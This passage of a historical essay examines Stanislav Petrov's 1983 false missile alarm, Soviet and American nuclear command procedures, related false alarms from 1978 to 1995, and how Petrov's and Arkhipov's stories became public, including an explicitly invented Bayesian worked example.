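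In an Associated Press interview carried by the Los Angeles Times, Petrov also said he had no time to think about the fate of the world. He was trying to decide how far to trust the computer. A film about him instead has him say that he didn't want to be responsible for a nuclear war.

Petrov believed that another officer would have reported an attack, though no one seems to have asked his colleagues. He told the BBC that they were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders, while he alone had a civilian education. Biographies say that he graduated from a military aviation engineering academy in Kiev in 1972, so by "civilian" he may have meant that he had trained as an engineer. His work on Oko's software is a stronger reason to think he was unusually well placed to doubt the system.

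### The reprimand and the repairs

Petrov recalled that Colonel-General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces, praised him immediately afterwards, but the Los Angeles Times article states that his commanding officer did not support him at the time. Both could be true if Votintsev approved of the decision but did nothing for him once the investigation began. Votintsev later made the incident public.

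The investigators pressed Petrov about why he hadn't recorded events as they happened. A few days after the alarm, he received an official reprimand for mistakes in the logbook. In the account that Forden and colleagues relied on, Petrov said, much as he told others, that the investigators wanted to make him a scapegoat because blaming human error was easier than admitting that the military had rushed a flawed system into service.

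He got no reward either. In a 2004 interview quoted by Russia Matters, he said that if his superiors had honoured him, "someone would have had to take the rap" for the fault, probably including influential scientists who had designed the system. The semi-official Russian history gives this some support by describing a stern conversation between the defence minister and Oko's chief designer.

Petrov left the service in 1984 and insisted that nobody had made him leave, although popular accounts sometimes say that the army forced him out. His superiors had moved him to a less sensitive post. After leaving, he took a job at the research institute that had developed the early-warning system, which suggests that he was not in real disgrace. However, he did suffer a nervous breakdown, and he retired at the same rank he had held on the night of the alarm.

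Engineers rewrote the program to filter out reflections better. In 1984 the Soviet Union also began keeping a satellite in geostationary orbit over the Atlantic, where it stayed above one point on the equator and could watch the American missile fields all day. A cloud that reflected sunlight toward one satellite would be unlikely to reflect it toward another in a different orbit at the same time.

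Forden and colleagues treat this second viewpoint as consistent with their explanation of the alarm. This is weak support, because Podvig reports that the Soviet Union had registered the satellite's position in 1981 and planned to start using it in 1982, though the false alarm may have made the backup more urgent. The new satellite was the same type as the others and looked across the rim of the Earth at the same shallow angle, so the Sun could still blind it. It made Oko safer mainly because operators could now compare two views that were unlikely to go wrong at the same time.

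## What the Soviet command would have done if the 1983 alarm had been confirmed

If Petrov had told headquarters the attack was real, officers at three higher command posts would still have had to judge the warning before Soviet leaders decided anything. Specialists disagree about what those leaders would have done.

Bruce Blair, the former Minuteman launch officer, believed the Soviet command would have retaliated if it had heard of an attack and had only minutes to decide. Futility Closet's *Close Call* (2009) quotes his view that the alarm was "the closest we've come to accidental nuclear war". Pavel Podvig thinks nobody would have launched anything on the basis of a warning. In a 2022 post on his website, the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, he argues that the alarm could at most have led to a preliminary command, which makes a launch possible but does not order one.

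Blair and Podvig are partly answering different questions. Blair assumes the leaders already believe missiles are coming. Podvig asks whether this alarm could have convinced them, and what they could have ordered if it had.

### The preliminary command

Petrov's centre belonged to one division of the Soviet early-warning army. According to Podvig (2025), *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, the army's command post added its own assessment to a warning and passed it to the main command centre of the Air Defence Forces, which informed the General Staff. Only the General Staff could start the procedure for using nuclear weapons. Podvig thinks the 1983 alarm went up this whole chain automatically, followed by Petrov's assessment. Alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly.

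If the General Staff had accepted the alarm, its duty officer would have called the country's leaders over a secure network. Podvig believes the call had to include the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they had agreed to act, they would have sent the preliminary command from terminals called Cheget, the Soviet "nuclear briefcases". Podvig describes the system in its developed form, and it isn't clear which parts were working in September 1983.

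In peacetime, the equipment could not carry out a launch order at all. The table shows how the two commands differed, by Podvig's account.

| | Preliminary command | Launch order |
|---|---|---|
| When leaders could give it | After an alarm, or earlier in a serious crisis | After confirmed nuclear explosions on Soviet territory |
| Who gave it | The country's leaders, jointly | The same leaders, or a reserve command post if they were lost |
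| What it did | Connected the command links, so that a launch order could get through | Fired the missiles |

The leaders could have issued the preliminary command fairly readily, because it did not commit them to anything. They could also have chosen not to respond after an explosion. Gennady Khromov, a former Soviet official, told Podvig that the leaders might have treated a single missile, or even a single detonation, as an accident.

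A preliminary command would still have carried some risk. It gave a reserve command post authority to launch under certain conditions, and American intelligence might have noticed the change. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, warns that an enemy could mistake higher readiness for preparations to attack. It adds that American intelligence had missed the few earlier Soviet nuclear alerts, which were limited.

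### Did the Soviet Union plan to launch on warning?

The 2001 chapter contradicts Podvig's current view. It calls a "launch-on-warning strike" the main option in Soviet doctrine and a book by Blair the most complete description of the command system. Podvig changed his mind after reading Khromov's handwritten notes in a copy of Blair's book. Khromov had worked since the 1960s with the Military Industrial Commission, which oversaw Soviet weapons programmes.

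The confusion comes largely from one Russian term, *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar*, roughly a "retaliatory-meeting strike", which Western writers often translate as launch on warning. In the notes published by the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019), Khromov explained that leaders could give the order "only after first nuclear explosions" on their territory. The term therefore describes launch under attack, and even that option was new in 1983. The Soviet Union had only recently begun the expensive work of hardening missiles so that they could launch during a nuclear attack. Until then, it had relied on deep second strike, which meant retaliating after the attack was over.

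The locations of the two countries' radars support Khromov's account. The United States had radars in Greenland and Britain, far forward of its own territory, but the Soviet Union had no comparable radars abroad, so its radars could confirm a satellite warning only late in a missile's flight. Podvig argues that the designers therefore built a system that didn't require leaders to decide before the first warheads landed.

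The best evidence for Blair's reading is Hines's doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (1995), which is based on interviews with former Soviet officers, officials and weapons specialists. Hines concludes that by the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had the missiles and communications to launch on warning. The military prepared to do that, to strike first, and to retaliate after an attack, but it clearly disliked the last option. Many commanders remembered the German invasion of 1941, and Andrei Grechko, defence minister until 1976, reportedly did not want to wait to be attacked first again.

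They also had a practical reason not to wait. A. S. Kalashnikov, a missile tester who had held a senior post in the Strategic Rocket Forces, calculated that poor communications would leave the country able to launch only 2 percent of its missiles after an all-out attack, or about 51 of the 2,558 launchers he counted in 1975. Two research institutes estimated 6 and 10 percent. Podvig argues that Soviet planners felt little pressure to use their missiles before losing them, because a small surviving force could still do enough damage. He cites a document in which the military expected 15 percent of its mobile launchers to survive and destroy 80 American targets. But most mobile intercontinental missiles entered service after 1983, so the document is weak evidence of what leaders believed that September.

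Hines's witnesses used the same Russian term that Khromov thought Westerners had misunderstood, so some of what Hines calls launch on warning may have been launch under attack. The witnesses also disagree with Khromov about dates. General Igor Illarionov, an aide to the later defence minister Dmitry Ustinov, said that the leadership formally adopted the retaliatory-meeting strike after a meeting in 1969, more than a decade before the hardening programme that Khromov described.

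It is also uncertain whether the rule about waiting for explosions could have stopped determined leaders. When a reader of his site asked whether the General Secretary could have ordered an immediate launch, Podvig replied that nobody could skip the preliminary command and that the General Secretary could not act alone. But he did not say that anything would have prevented the leaders from agreeing to send both commands, one after the other. In his 2025 paper he accepts that the system could technically have launched on warning.

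The 2001 chapter describes another obstacle, which would have applied even if leaders were willing to launch on warning. The launch order required a "missile attack" signal, and for American land-based missiles that signal required radar to confirm what the satellites had detected. Even if Petrov had reported the alarm as real, radar would not have confirmed the five missiles. The General Secretary and the defence minister could order the central command post to generate the signal by hand, a procedure intended for a first strike. To retaliate for the false attack of 1983 before any explosion, they would have had to use this procedure without radar confirmation.

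Hines's interviews suggest that the leaders might have hesitated. During a 1972 exercise, officers showed Leonid Brezhnev the results of a simulated American strike that would have killed 80 million Soviet citizens, then asked him to press a button to retaliate. General Andrian Danilevich, who was there, recalled that Brezhnev turned pale, trembled and repeatedly asked Grechko whether it was really an exercise. Danilevich said that political leaders did not take part in another nuclear exercise before 1990.

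Yuri Andropov, General Secretary in 1983, would therefore have faced the decision without practice. Beside him would have been Ustinov and the chief of the General Staff, Nikolai Ogarkov, whose relations with each other had become so bad by 1982 that they disrupted the defence ministry's work. The military doubted that the politicians would react in time to a real attack, but inexperienced leaders might also have followed whatever their generals recommended.

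### Earlier Soviet false alarms

Two earlier incidents give some idea of what happened when nobody stopped an alarm at the first post. On 13 January 1978, the commander of a radar unit in the Soviet Far East was showing his equipment to a senior party official and ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The training data showed missiles coming from China, and the alarm reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the missiles were expected to land.

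In March 1979 a computer treated the path of an American missile used for calibration as a real attack. Podvig reports that neither this alarm nor the 1983 one started the procedure for a retaliatory launch.

The 1978 incident is useful evidence because the warning came from radar and Petrov's counterpart caused it rather than dismissing it. Officers higher up caught the mistake with little time left. This supports Podvig's belief that they would probably have caught an error by Petrov too, though an attack from China was a different threat from one by the United States. In 2022 he called it "certain" that someone would have recognised the 1983 alarm as false, but added in the same post that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed it. In 2025 he was more cautious, saying that someone would likely have recognised it as false.

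In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces. Only one obeyed; the others recognised that the order was a mistake and did not follow the standard procedure. The order was not a launch order, so the incident shows only that crews did not automatically obey every instruction.

### Perimeter

Soviet engineers designed Perimeter to get a launch order through after an American strike had killed the country's leaders or cut their communications. Western writers often call it the Dead Hand. It used command rockets, which would fly over the missile fields and broadcast launch codes for 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in silos could then launch without action by their crews.

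According to the 2001 chapter, the command system allowed a launch without a direct order from the leadership only if three conditions held:

- The leaders had given permission in advance, probably together with the preliminary command.
- The equipment had lost contact with the leaders.
- Sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

According to Podvig's 2025 paper, the reserve post also had to establish that the General Staff's central command post was gone. A false alarm could have led the leaders to give permission, but it could not have caused nuclear explosions. A loss of communications would not have been enough by itself.

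The National Security Archive describes the system as semi-automatic, with a few soldiers in a deep bunker who would launch the command rockets. Accounts of this crew differ. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, mentions three duty officers, while the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising a magazine article, describes one man with a launch button. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* includes a passage from the same article in which this person could be a senior minister or a 25-year-old officer fresh from the academy. Podvig says it is unknown how much freedom the crew had to decide against a launch.

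The designers did consider leaving people out. In their original plan, leaders could switch the system on early, and it would launch the command rockets unless ordered to stop within a set time. The 2001 chapter reports that the Soviet Union rejected this mode partly because nobody could be sure of stopping it. Podvig also found Soviet documents from the 1980s that discuss warning the enemy when automatic operation began, presumably to deter an attack on the leadership. The idea lacked support, and he concludes that the system never worked this way.

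Perimeter made Blair uneasy because it combined so much automation with so few people. Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Strategic Rocket Forces, thought it made a mistaken launch less likely. He explains in Thompson (2009), the magazine article behind many later accounts, that leaders who received an ambiguous warning could activate Perimeter and wait, because retaliation no longer depended on their survival. If the warning was false, they could switch it off.

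But Perimeter was probably not available in September 1983. *The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009) describes a test on 13 November 1984, when a missile left Kapustin Yar, in southern Russia, and an intercontinental missile took off in Kazakhstan about forty minutes later. Beudot dates the system's entry into service to 1985. If these dates are right, Perimeter could not have launched missiles in response to Petrov's alarm or given Andropov the reassurance that Yarynich valued. The Soviet Union had other reserve command centres, but leaders who feared losing control in the first few minutes had a stronger reason in 1983 than in 1985 to act early.

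### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the upper atmosphere. It climbed to about 1,500 kilometres, where a Russian early-warning radar on the Kola peninsula could detect it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, the radar's operators reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination. A general on duty passed the alert to the highest level. He may have feared that a single missile from an American submarine would explode high above Russia and disable its electronics before a larger attack.

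President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "little black case" for the first time. He said he had contacted the Defence Ministry and his commanders and followed the missile's path "from start to finish", according to EurAsian Times' *"5 Minutes" To Nuclear Attack!*. There is no official account of what his terminal showed. Terminals used by senior officers displayed the size of a possible attack and where the warheads were likely to land, so they would have shown at most one missile. The missile's flight lasted 24 minutes, and popular accounts say the alert lasted about eight.

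Podvig doubts that Yeltsin used the case that day. No knowledgeable source without an interest in the story has confirmed it, and some evidence suggests that officials showed him how the terminal worked a day later. Podvig's source for the later demonstration is a 2014 message from Blair. The first Russian news report wrongly claimed that missile defences had shot the rocket down. Russia had none in the area, and the news agency withdrew the report about an hour later.

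Norway had announced the launch in a letter that its foreign ministry sent to embassies in Oslo on 21 December 1994, reproduced by the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2005). The letter identified the rocket as a four-stage Black Brant XII, gave a launch period from 15 January to 10 February, and listed where its stages would fall. It omitted how high the rocket would climb and that it was much larger than anything previously launched from Andøya. Podvig suggests that the letter got lost in the Russian bureaucracy, or that someone registered it without noticing the rocket's size. After more than 600 launches from the site, another one may have seemed routine.

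EUCOM, the American military command for Europe, says Russia "almost launches a nuclear attack". The risk researcher Seth Baum, quoted in Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*, lists the event among possible near misses. The Russian military, however, insisted that the system had stopped the alarm as it should, according to PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*. EUCOM's claim goes beyond the evidence, because Podvig knows of no account in which anyone issued even a preliminary command. The Russian military's version is also difficult to check, because the Russian government has never published the details.

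The 1995 alarm gives Podvig's reading limited support. If Yeltsin told the truth, the alarm reached him and he watched the missile without preparing a launch. Relations with the United States were far better than in 1983, and he faced one missile instead of five. But the 1995 warning was more convincing in one way, because the radar was tracking a real rocket.

### The tension of 1983

Soviet leaders in 1983 feared that the new Pershing II missiles bound for West Germany could kill them with almost no warning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. That fear could have made them less willing to wait for explosions before retaliating, but the Pershings had not arrived by September. The missiles that Petrov's system reported seemed to come from Montana and would have taken much longer to arrive than Pershings. Leaders could have assumed that closer missiles, which the satellites did not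 monitor, were also on their way, but no radar showed any.

Tension could also have weakened the safeguards, because leaders could issue the preliminary command before any warning arrived if the forces were already on high alert. In National Security Archive (2018), Viktor Yesin, who served in the Strategic Rocket Forces, recalls that his and other nuclear units went on combat alert that November, during the NATO exercise Able Archer 83. Ogarkov and the commander of the rocket forces followed events constantly, although Yesin never came close to launching. An alarm like Petrov's might have been more dangerous then, particularly if radar had seemed to confirm it. There is no evidence of a similar alert on 26 September.

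Podvig has the stronger case for the night of the alarm. Retaliation would have required several command posts to accept the warning and the leaders to act without radar confirmation. By Khromov's account, the leaders would also have had to break their own rule about waiting for explosions. Hines's evidence makes that rule less certain, but the other obstacles remain. Blair's prediction is more plausible for a false alarm from both satellites and radar during a crisis.

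Three documents that could help show what the Soviet command would have done are not public. The Soviet rules for nuclear command in 1983 would show whether leaders could legally and physically launch before an explosion. The General Staff's log for 26 September would show how its officers treated the warning and whether they contacted Andropov. A high-level commission investigated the alarm and reported to the defence minister, so its report may cover both subjects.

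## How the officers reasoned and what the alert criteria left out

The officers who dismissed the American warnings of 1979 and 1980 relied mainly on a check built into the system. They compared the warnings with data from the satellites and radars, which were working and had detected nothing. Petrov couldn't check his alarm against radar in its first minutes, and the men on B-59 had no instrument that could show whether a war had started. They had to think about what an enemy would do, or how far to trust their own equipment, and the formal alert criteria barely covered either question.

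The table compares the evidence in the four cases. For B-59, it uses the accounts of Ketov and Leonenko, in which Arkhipov called Savitsky back while the submarine was on the surface.

| | B-59, 1962 | November 1979 | June 1980 | September 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the apparent attack | Gunfire around one boat | 1,400 missiles, which suggested a real attack | Anything from 2 to 2,020 missiles | Five missiles, which suggested a false alarm |
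| Political setting | A crisis that made war believable | Strained, but no crisis | Worse, but no crisis | Very tense |
| Independent sensors | None | Working and silent | Working and silent | Radar silent, but too early to mean much; operators using other telescopes saw nothing |
| Pattern of the data | No data | Discrepancies within a minute | Numbers that followed no sequence and differed between posts | An alert that seemed too strong |
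| Knowledge of faults | None recorded | NORAD knew that testing on live equipment was risky | By 6 June, a similar failure three days earlier | Petrov had worked on the software |
| Opponent's intent | A signal light that Arkhipov took for a message | None recorded | None recorded | Petrov expected a massive attack |

The political setting was the least dependable of these. It helped the Americans in November 1979, when a surprise attack would have had no apparent political cause. In October 1962 it misled Savitsky, who by Orlov's account thought the war might already have begun. Dubivko, on B-36, overcame the same problem only because he had recent news from Moscow.

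### What the criteria measured

According to Hart and Goldwater, the American satellite system compared each source of heat with infrared signatures recorded from earlier Soviet missiles. Oko's computer also ran a bright point through a series of checks and rated the result's reliability. A high rating meant that the signal looked like a missile, so sunlight on a cloud could receive one if it looked similar enough.

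*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a master's thesis by an American naval lieutenant, breaks the warning process into timed steps. In the first 30 seconds after a launch, the satellite system sent a "quick look" report of a possible missile. Over the next minute and a half it worked out the launch point and direction, and it took about 30 seconds more to label the event a threat or no threat. A second sensor might need another three to seven minutes to detect an ICBM. In Marsh's examples, leaders then had 22 minutes left to decide how to respond to ICBMs, but only four for missiles launched from submarines.

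NORAD's commander rated confidence in each assessment as high or low. Marsh writes that the commander reported high confidence when more than one family of sensors confirmed the threat. But people also used the phrase for a single sensor, as NORAD did in October 1979 when one radar tracked the falling rocket body off Oregon. That rating may have been fair for the track itself, but it was a poor guide to whether anyone had fired a missile.

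The criteria became easier to meet in a crisis. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Bruce Blair's account of how NORAD combined its evidence. NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, meaning what analysts believed about Soviet intentions. Positive signs from any two were enough for high confidence. So if intelligence already pointed towards war, a positive sign from one type of sensor was enough.

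NORAD also worried that saboteurs might disable a sensor before an attack. According to Blair, during a crisis it was prepared to treat an unexplained sensor failure as a positive sign of attack, although at other times it would treat a failed radar as a repair job.

Soviet practice may have shifted similarly. Barrett and colleagues cite Podvig's 2001 book for the view that satellite signals might matter less once forces were on high alert. Radar alone could then produce a "missile attack" signal, though perhaps with stricter criteria and longer tracking.

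NORAD's formula accounted for politics, but not for an officer's suspicion that the display was wrong or the question of why an enemy would attack in this particular way.

### An invented example in Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how much each piece of evidence should change an officer's mind. It compares how often a real attack would produce what he sees with how often a false alarm would:

odds of attack = P(attack) × P(display | attack) ÷ P(false alarm with this display)

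All the figures that follow are invented. Suppose that on any one watch the chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000, and the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 1,000, whatever size of attack it shows. Suppose also that a real attack would show only five missiles 1 time in 100. An officer who sees five missiles then gets:

(1/100,000 × 1/100) ÷ 1/1,000 = 1/10,000

The odds that the attack is real are 1 to 10,000. A factor of 100 comes from the rarity of attacks compared with false alarms, and another factor of 100 comes from the small number of missiles.

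In a crisis the chance of an attack might rise to 1 in 100. If the screen shows a massive attack, which a real attacker would launch half the time, the odds become:

(1/100 × 1/2) ÷ 1/1,000 = 5

The odds are now 5 to 1 in favour of a real attack. Suppose the officer checks a second, independent sensor that would miss 1 attack in 100, and it shows nothing. That multiplies the odds by 1/100, bringing them down to 1 to 20. The table shows other combinations. Where the second sensor also reports an attack, the calculation assumes that it gives a false alarm 1 time in 1,000, independently of the first.

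| Setting | First display | Second sensor | Odds of a real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | Five missiles | Not checked | 1 to 10,000 |
| Peacetime | Massive | Not checked | 1 to 200 |
| Peacetime | Massive | Also shows an attack | About 5 to 1 |
| Crisis | Five missiles | Not checked | 1 to 10 |
| Crisis | Massive | Not checked | 5 to 1 |
| Crisis | Massive | Silent | 1 to 20 |

On these figures, an officer in peacetime should doubt even a display showing a massive attack until a second sensor confirms it. The Americans behaved roughly this way in November 1979. In a crisis, the same display would be frightening, and it would matter far more if a second sensor detected nothing. Even then, odds of 1 to 20 would leave almost a 5 percent chance that missiles were on their way, which is too high for anyone to relax.

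The calculation also shows a weakness in the formula Blair describes, which counts positive signs but ignores the evidence against an attack when a working sensor detects nothing. A crisis and one massive display supply two positive signs out of three, which is enough for high confidence. But if the third source is a working sensor that shows nothing, the odds in the example are 20 to 1 against an attack.

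A sensor's silence is evidence against an attack only if the sensor could have detected one by then, so the empty radar screens should hardly have changed Petrov's odds at first. A sensor might also be silent because an enemy has disabled it. If that happened in 1 out of 10 attacks, the last row of the table would be about 1 to 2 instead of 1 to 20, so NORAD's fear of sabotage was reasonable.

Petrov later put the odds at 50-50. With the other invented figures unchanged, five missiles would give even odds only if he thought the chance of an attack during that watch was about 1 in 10. He probably meant that he didn't know, though he may have thought war was that likely, or given less weight to the number of missiles than later accounts suggest.

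*Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* proposes turning this reasoning into a formal decision rule. It recommends a likelihood ratio test built from the prior chance of attack and the probabilities of detection and false alarm. The test compares how well an attack and a false alarm would explain the same signal, and sets a threshold for treating it as an attack.

The probabilities are hard to estimate. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* treats them as degrees of belief and warns that they may be fuzzy because there is so little evidence behind them. NORAD could have counted its false data, though it kept no records before June 1980, but there had been no missile attacks on the United States to count. If the officer in the example had put the chance of an attack in a crisis at 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 100, the final odds would have been 1 to 2 instead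 of 1 to 20. The arithmetic is useful for showing which assumptions matter, but I would not want a computer to act on it.

### The limits of "too few missiles"

Petrov reasoned, as Forden and colleagues summarize it, that nobody starts a war with just five missiles. According to Russia Matters, he described his decision as partly an educated guess. The argument was sensible that night, but it depended on how many missiles his screen showed.

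In November 1979, the screens showed 1,400 missiles, and an officer who judged by size alone would have concluded that the attack was real. The biggest displays in these episodes were all false, although Marsh writes that a massive launch "strongly indicates a real attack" and that the hard case is a single missile. The size of these displays helped the officers only because the other sensors detected nothing.

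The argument could also lead an officer to dismiss a real attack. An enemy might fire a few missiles at the capital to kill the leaders, or explode one high in the atmosphere to disable electronics before the main attack. In 1995 the Russian general on duty may have feared that a single Norwegian rocket was such an attack. An enemy who learned that officers ignored small attacks would have a reason to start with one.

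Five missiles might also be real without being the start of a war. A crew could launch by accident or without authority, and the Americans kept a separate conference, NUCFLASH, for such events. Petrov reasoned from "nobody would start a war this way" to "the system is wrong", but the first statement doesn't rule out an accidental or unauthorized launch. He needed his other reasons, such as his doubts about Oko, to conclude that the system was wrong.

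Even the missile count could be wrong. Marsh notes that four or five missiles sometimes looked like 30, especially when there was debris. One missile could also appear as two if two sensors placed its launch in different spots.

A better argument for caution about a small attack doesn't require the officer to know whether it is real. If he wrongly dismisses five missiles, his country will probably still have most of its forces and can retaliate later, which may not be true if he wrongly dismisses 1,400. Waiting is therefore less risky when the number is small. This argument fails if the attack targets the leadership, unless someone else can still order retaliation.

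If Petrov's instructors had taught him that the Americans would begin with a few missiles aimed at Moscow, he could have taken the same five bright points for the start of a war. Podvig warns in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* that the assumptions behind a procedure also affect an officer's "sound judgement". But he ends by saying that a human operator who can't conclude that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles "won't really help you". That conclusion is itself an assumption about the enemy, so his warning applies to it too.

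### Rules, software and doubt

Several of the officers' reasons later became rules or equipment. After June 1980, SAC's duty officer was required under most conditions to compare NORAD's warning with data coming directly from the sensors before he alerted the bombers. That comparison had given the best reason to doubt the June warnings. NORAD's new display of outgoing messages let its staff see what the other posts were seeing. The GAO expected the changes to test procedures and message checks to prevent repeats of the November 1979 and June 1980 false alarms. On the Soviet side, a second viewing angle and better filters helped screen out false alarms like the one Petrov had caught by doubting the satellites.

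By 1985 the Americans also had a procedure for checking a display that might be wrong. Marsh writes that NORAD's operators telephoned the ground stations to ask whether the same thing appeared there. If it didn't, the operators traced the fault, and the commander did not call a Threat Assessment Conference.

Software could have applied some of the officers' remaining reasons. A program could flag a count that rose implausibly fast, or missiles marked as landed that no sensor had detected at launch. It would do this faster than a tired officer and would not skip the check. A programmer could also set a minimum number of missiles, but would have to choose that number, and an enemy who discovered it could attack with fewer.

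These checks catch faults that somebody has thought of, and even then they can fail, as NORAD's software trap did on 6 June. The people on the telephone line still recognised the false numbers because they could compare them with everything else they knew.

For his knowledge of the system's faults to make a difference, an officer also needs some freedom to act on it. On 6 June 1980, SAC's duty officer had good reason to suspect the system, but his instructions required him to alert the bombers. Petrov, and the NMCC officer who held off from making a NUCFLASH call in October 1979, had more freedom to decide, or took it.

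An officer who is free to doubt the system may also doubt a correct warning. Marsh worried that decades without an attack had made one seem unthinkable, so that people might hesitate when it came. Giving officers more room to doubt, like waiting for a second sensor to agree, reduces false alarms but increases the risk of missing a real attack.

### Can such judgement be trained?

Petrov spoke of a funny feeling in his gut. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein held opposing views on whether to trust such feelings. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how often confident people are wrong, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options. Their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, sets out what they were able to agree on. It treats skilled intuition as recognition, in which a person notices a cue that brings back something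 they have learned.

They conclude that such skill can develop only when there are reliable cues to what is happening and people get enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. In one of their examples, a group of nurses could tell that newborn babies were developing dangerous infections before blood tests showed it. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they knew, but researchers who questioned them about particular cases found a range of cues, some of them not yet in the medical literature.

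Petrov's gut feeling could have been recognition of this kind. He had worked on Oko's software and may have noticed that the alert looked wrong before he could say why. That would help explain why he gave different reasons in different interviews, since skilled people often don't know which cues guided them. But an unskilled guess can feel the same, and nobody has tested whether Petrov could tell false alarms from real launches more often than his colleagues.

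Warning officers get practice at part of their job. American officers held routine conferences several times a day and usually learned soon afterwards what the sensors had picked up. They also watched real missiles, because the Soviet Union kept testing them. From this, an officer could learn what a launch and a falling rocket stage look like, and how his own equipment tends to fail.

An officer could not learn from experience what an attack looks like, because nobody has ever attacked the United States or the Soviet Union with nuclear missiles. One who called every warning false without looking at the screen would have been right every time, and his record would have matched that of the most skilled officer. Officers could learn from feedback only that they had sounded an alarm too quickly, because there had been no real attack that they were too slow to report.

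Kahneman and Klein call this kind of uneven skill "fractionated expertise", and they think most professionals have it. They cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that found expertise among photo interpreters and poor performance among intelligence analysts. When a warning officer judges whether a bright point is a missile, the task resembles the photo interpreter's work, while judging whether Washington would open a war with five missiles is closer to the analyst's. Petrov had to make both judgments, and his experience prepared him much better for the first.

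The two psychologists also warn against using confidence as a guide, because people tend to feel sure when the information in front of them is consistent, even if its quality is poor. The test data of November 1979 came from a simulated war, so it should have been more consistent than the data most faults produce. In June 1980, a bad chip scattered 2s through messages, and these were much easier to distrust. An officer trained only on faults like the one in 1980 might be badly prepared for consistent false data like that of 1979.

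Exercises can partly make up for officers' lack of experience with real attacks. Klein's fire commanders had learned from imagined fires as well as real ones. But an officer in an exercise learns what its designers think an attack looks like, including their mistakes about the enemy. He also has to see simulated attacks often enough to practise, and a person who sees one every month may come to expect one. The most useful exercises would probably mix simulated attacks with simulated faults, without telling the officers which was coming, and score them on both missed attacks and false alarms. Officers could at least practise checking the sensors and distrusting the display, which did most to resolve the American alarms.

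Computers have much the same problem. Kahneman and Klein write that a reliable algorithm needs a body of similar cases and a clear measure of success, and there are no real attacks to supply either. Algorithms do well in highly predictable tasks, such as checking the format of a message, where people fail mainly because their attention lapses. Kahneman and Klein add that people become less watchful when an algorithm is in charge, an effect called automation bias. An officer whose computer is rarely wrong also gets little practice at catching its errors.

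They do recommend one exercise that requires no past attacks. In a "premortem", people about to adopt a plan imagine that it has failed disastrously and take two minutes to write down why. That would be too slow during an alarm, but the people who write the checklists have time for it. They could imagine that an officer dismissed a warning of five missiles that were real, then that he believed a warning of 1,400 when there were none, and check whether their rules would have given him a way to find out the truth.

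## How the stories became public and then famous, 1990s to 2026

Most people who draw lessons from these episodes know them through films, awards and anniversary articles. Petrov and Arkhipov became famous that way long after the events, though neither started the publicity himself. The popular versions of their stories often differ from what the witnesses described.

### Petrov: a general, a tabloid and a film

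Petrov's story came out through Votintsev, the general who had praised him after the alarm. The Moscow Times (2017) reported that the Russian government had kept the alarm secret until 1993. Another news story, *'I was just doing my job'*, dates Votintsev's disclosure to 1998, when the German tabloid Bild reported it. Both dates could be right if an account appeared in 1993 but few people noticed it. Petrov's wife, Raisa, died in 1997 without knowing what he had done.

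Karl Schumacher, a German political activist, read the Bild report and flew to Russia to look for Petrov. He found him in a flat in Fryazino, outside Moscow, and invited him to Oberhausen, Germany, which Petrov visited in 1999. The Washington Post published Hoffman's interview the same year.

Much of the early publicity also aimed to help Petrov financially. Peace Magazine reprinted the article by Forden, Podvig and Postol (2001) in *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* and added an appeal for donations, because he was living on a pension of about 55 dollars a month. In May 2004 the Association of World Citizens, a San Francisco peace organisation, gave him an award in Moscow. CBS News reported in *Man Honored For Averting Nuke War* that the association was also trying to raise 1,000 dollars for him.

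The association honoured him again on 19 January 2006, in an auditorium at the United Nations in New York. The Moscow Times mentions the building but not the association, which makes it sound as if the UN gave the prize.

Russia's mission to the UN objected the same day. Bright Star Sound's *Skepticism*, a page on a website that promotes Petrov's story, summarises the mission's press release. The mission argued that no single person could have started or prevented a nuclear war, because a launch required confirmation from radar, satellites, intelligence and other sources. Bright Star Sound replied that frightened leaders might not have followed normal procedure in 1983. Russian officials had an interest in making their command system look safe, but their description broadly fits what Podvig later wrote about it.

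During the same visit, a Danish film company recorded Petrov meeting the American journalist Walter Cronkite. The footage was for *The Man Who Saved the World*, in which the director, Peter Anthony, combined documentary scenes with re-enactments of the alarm. According to Bright Star Sound, the film premiered in October 2014 at the Woodstock Film Festival in New York state.

| Award | Recipient | Place and date |
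|---|---|---|
| World Citizen Award | Petrov | Moscow, May 2004, and New York, January 2006 |
| German Media Award for 2011 | Petrov | Baden-Baden, February 2012 |
| Dresden Prize (25,000 euros) | Petrov | Dresden, February 2013 |
| Future of Life Award | Arkhipov, posthumously | London, October 2017 |
| Future of Life Award (50,000 dollars) | Petrov, posthumously | New York, September 2018 |

Petrov died on 19 May 2017, but the press did not report it for almost four months. Schumacher telephoned on 7 September to wish Petrov a happy birthday and learned of the death from Petrov's son.

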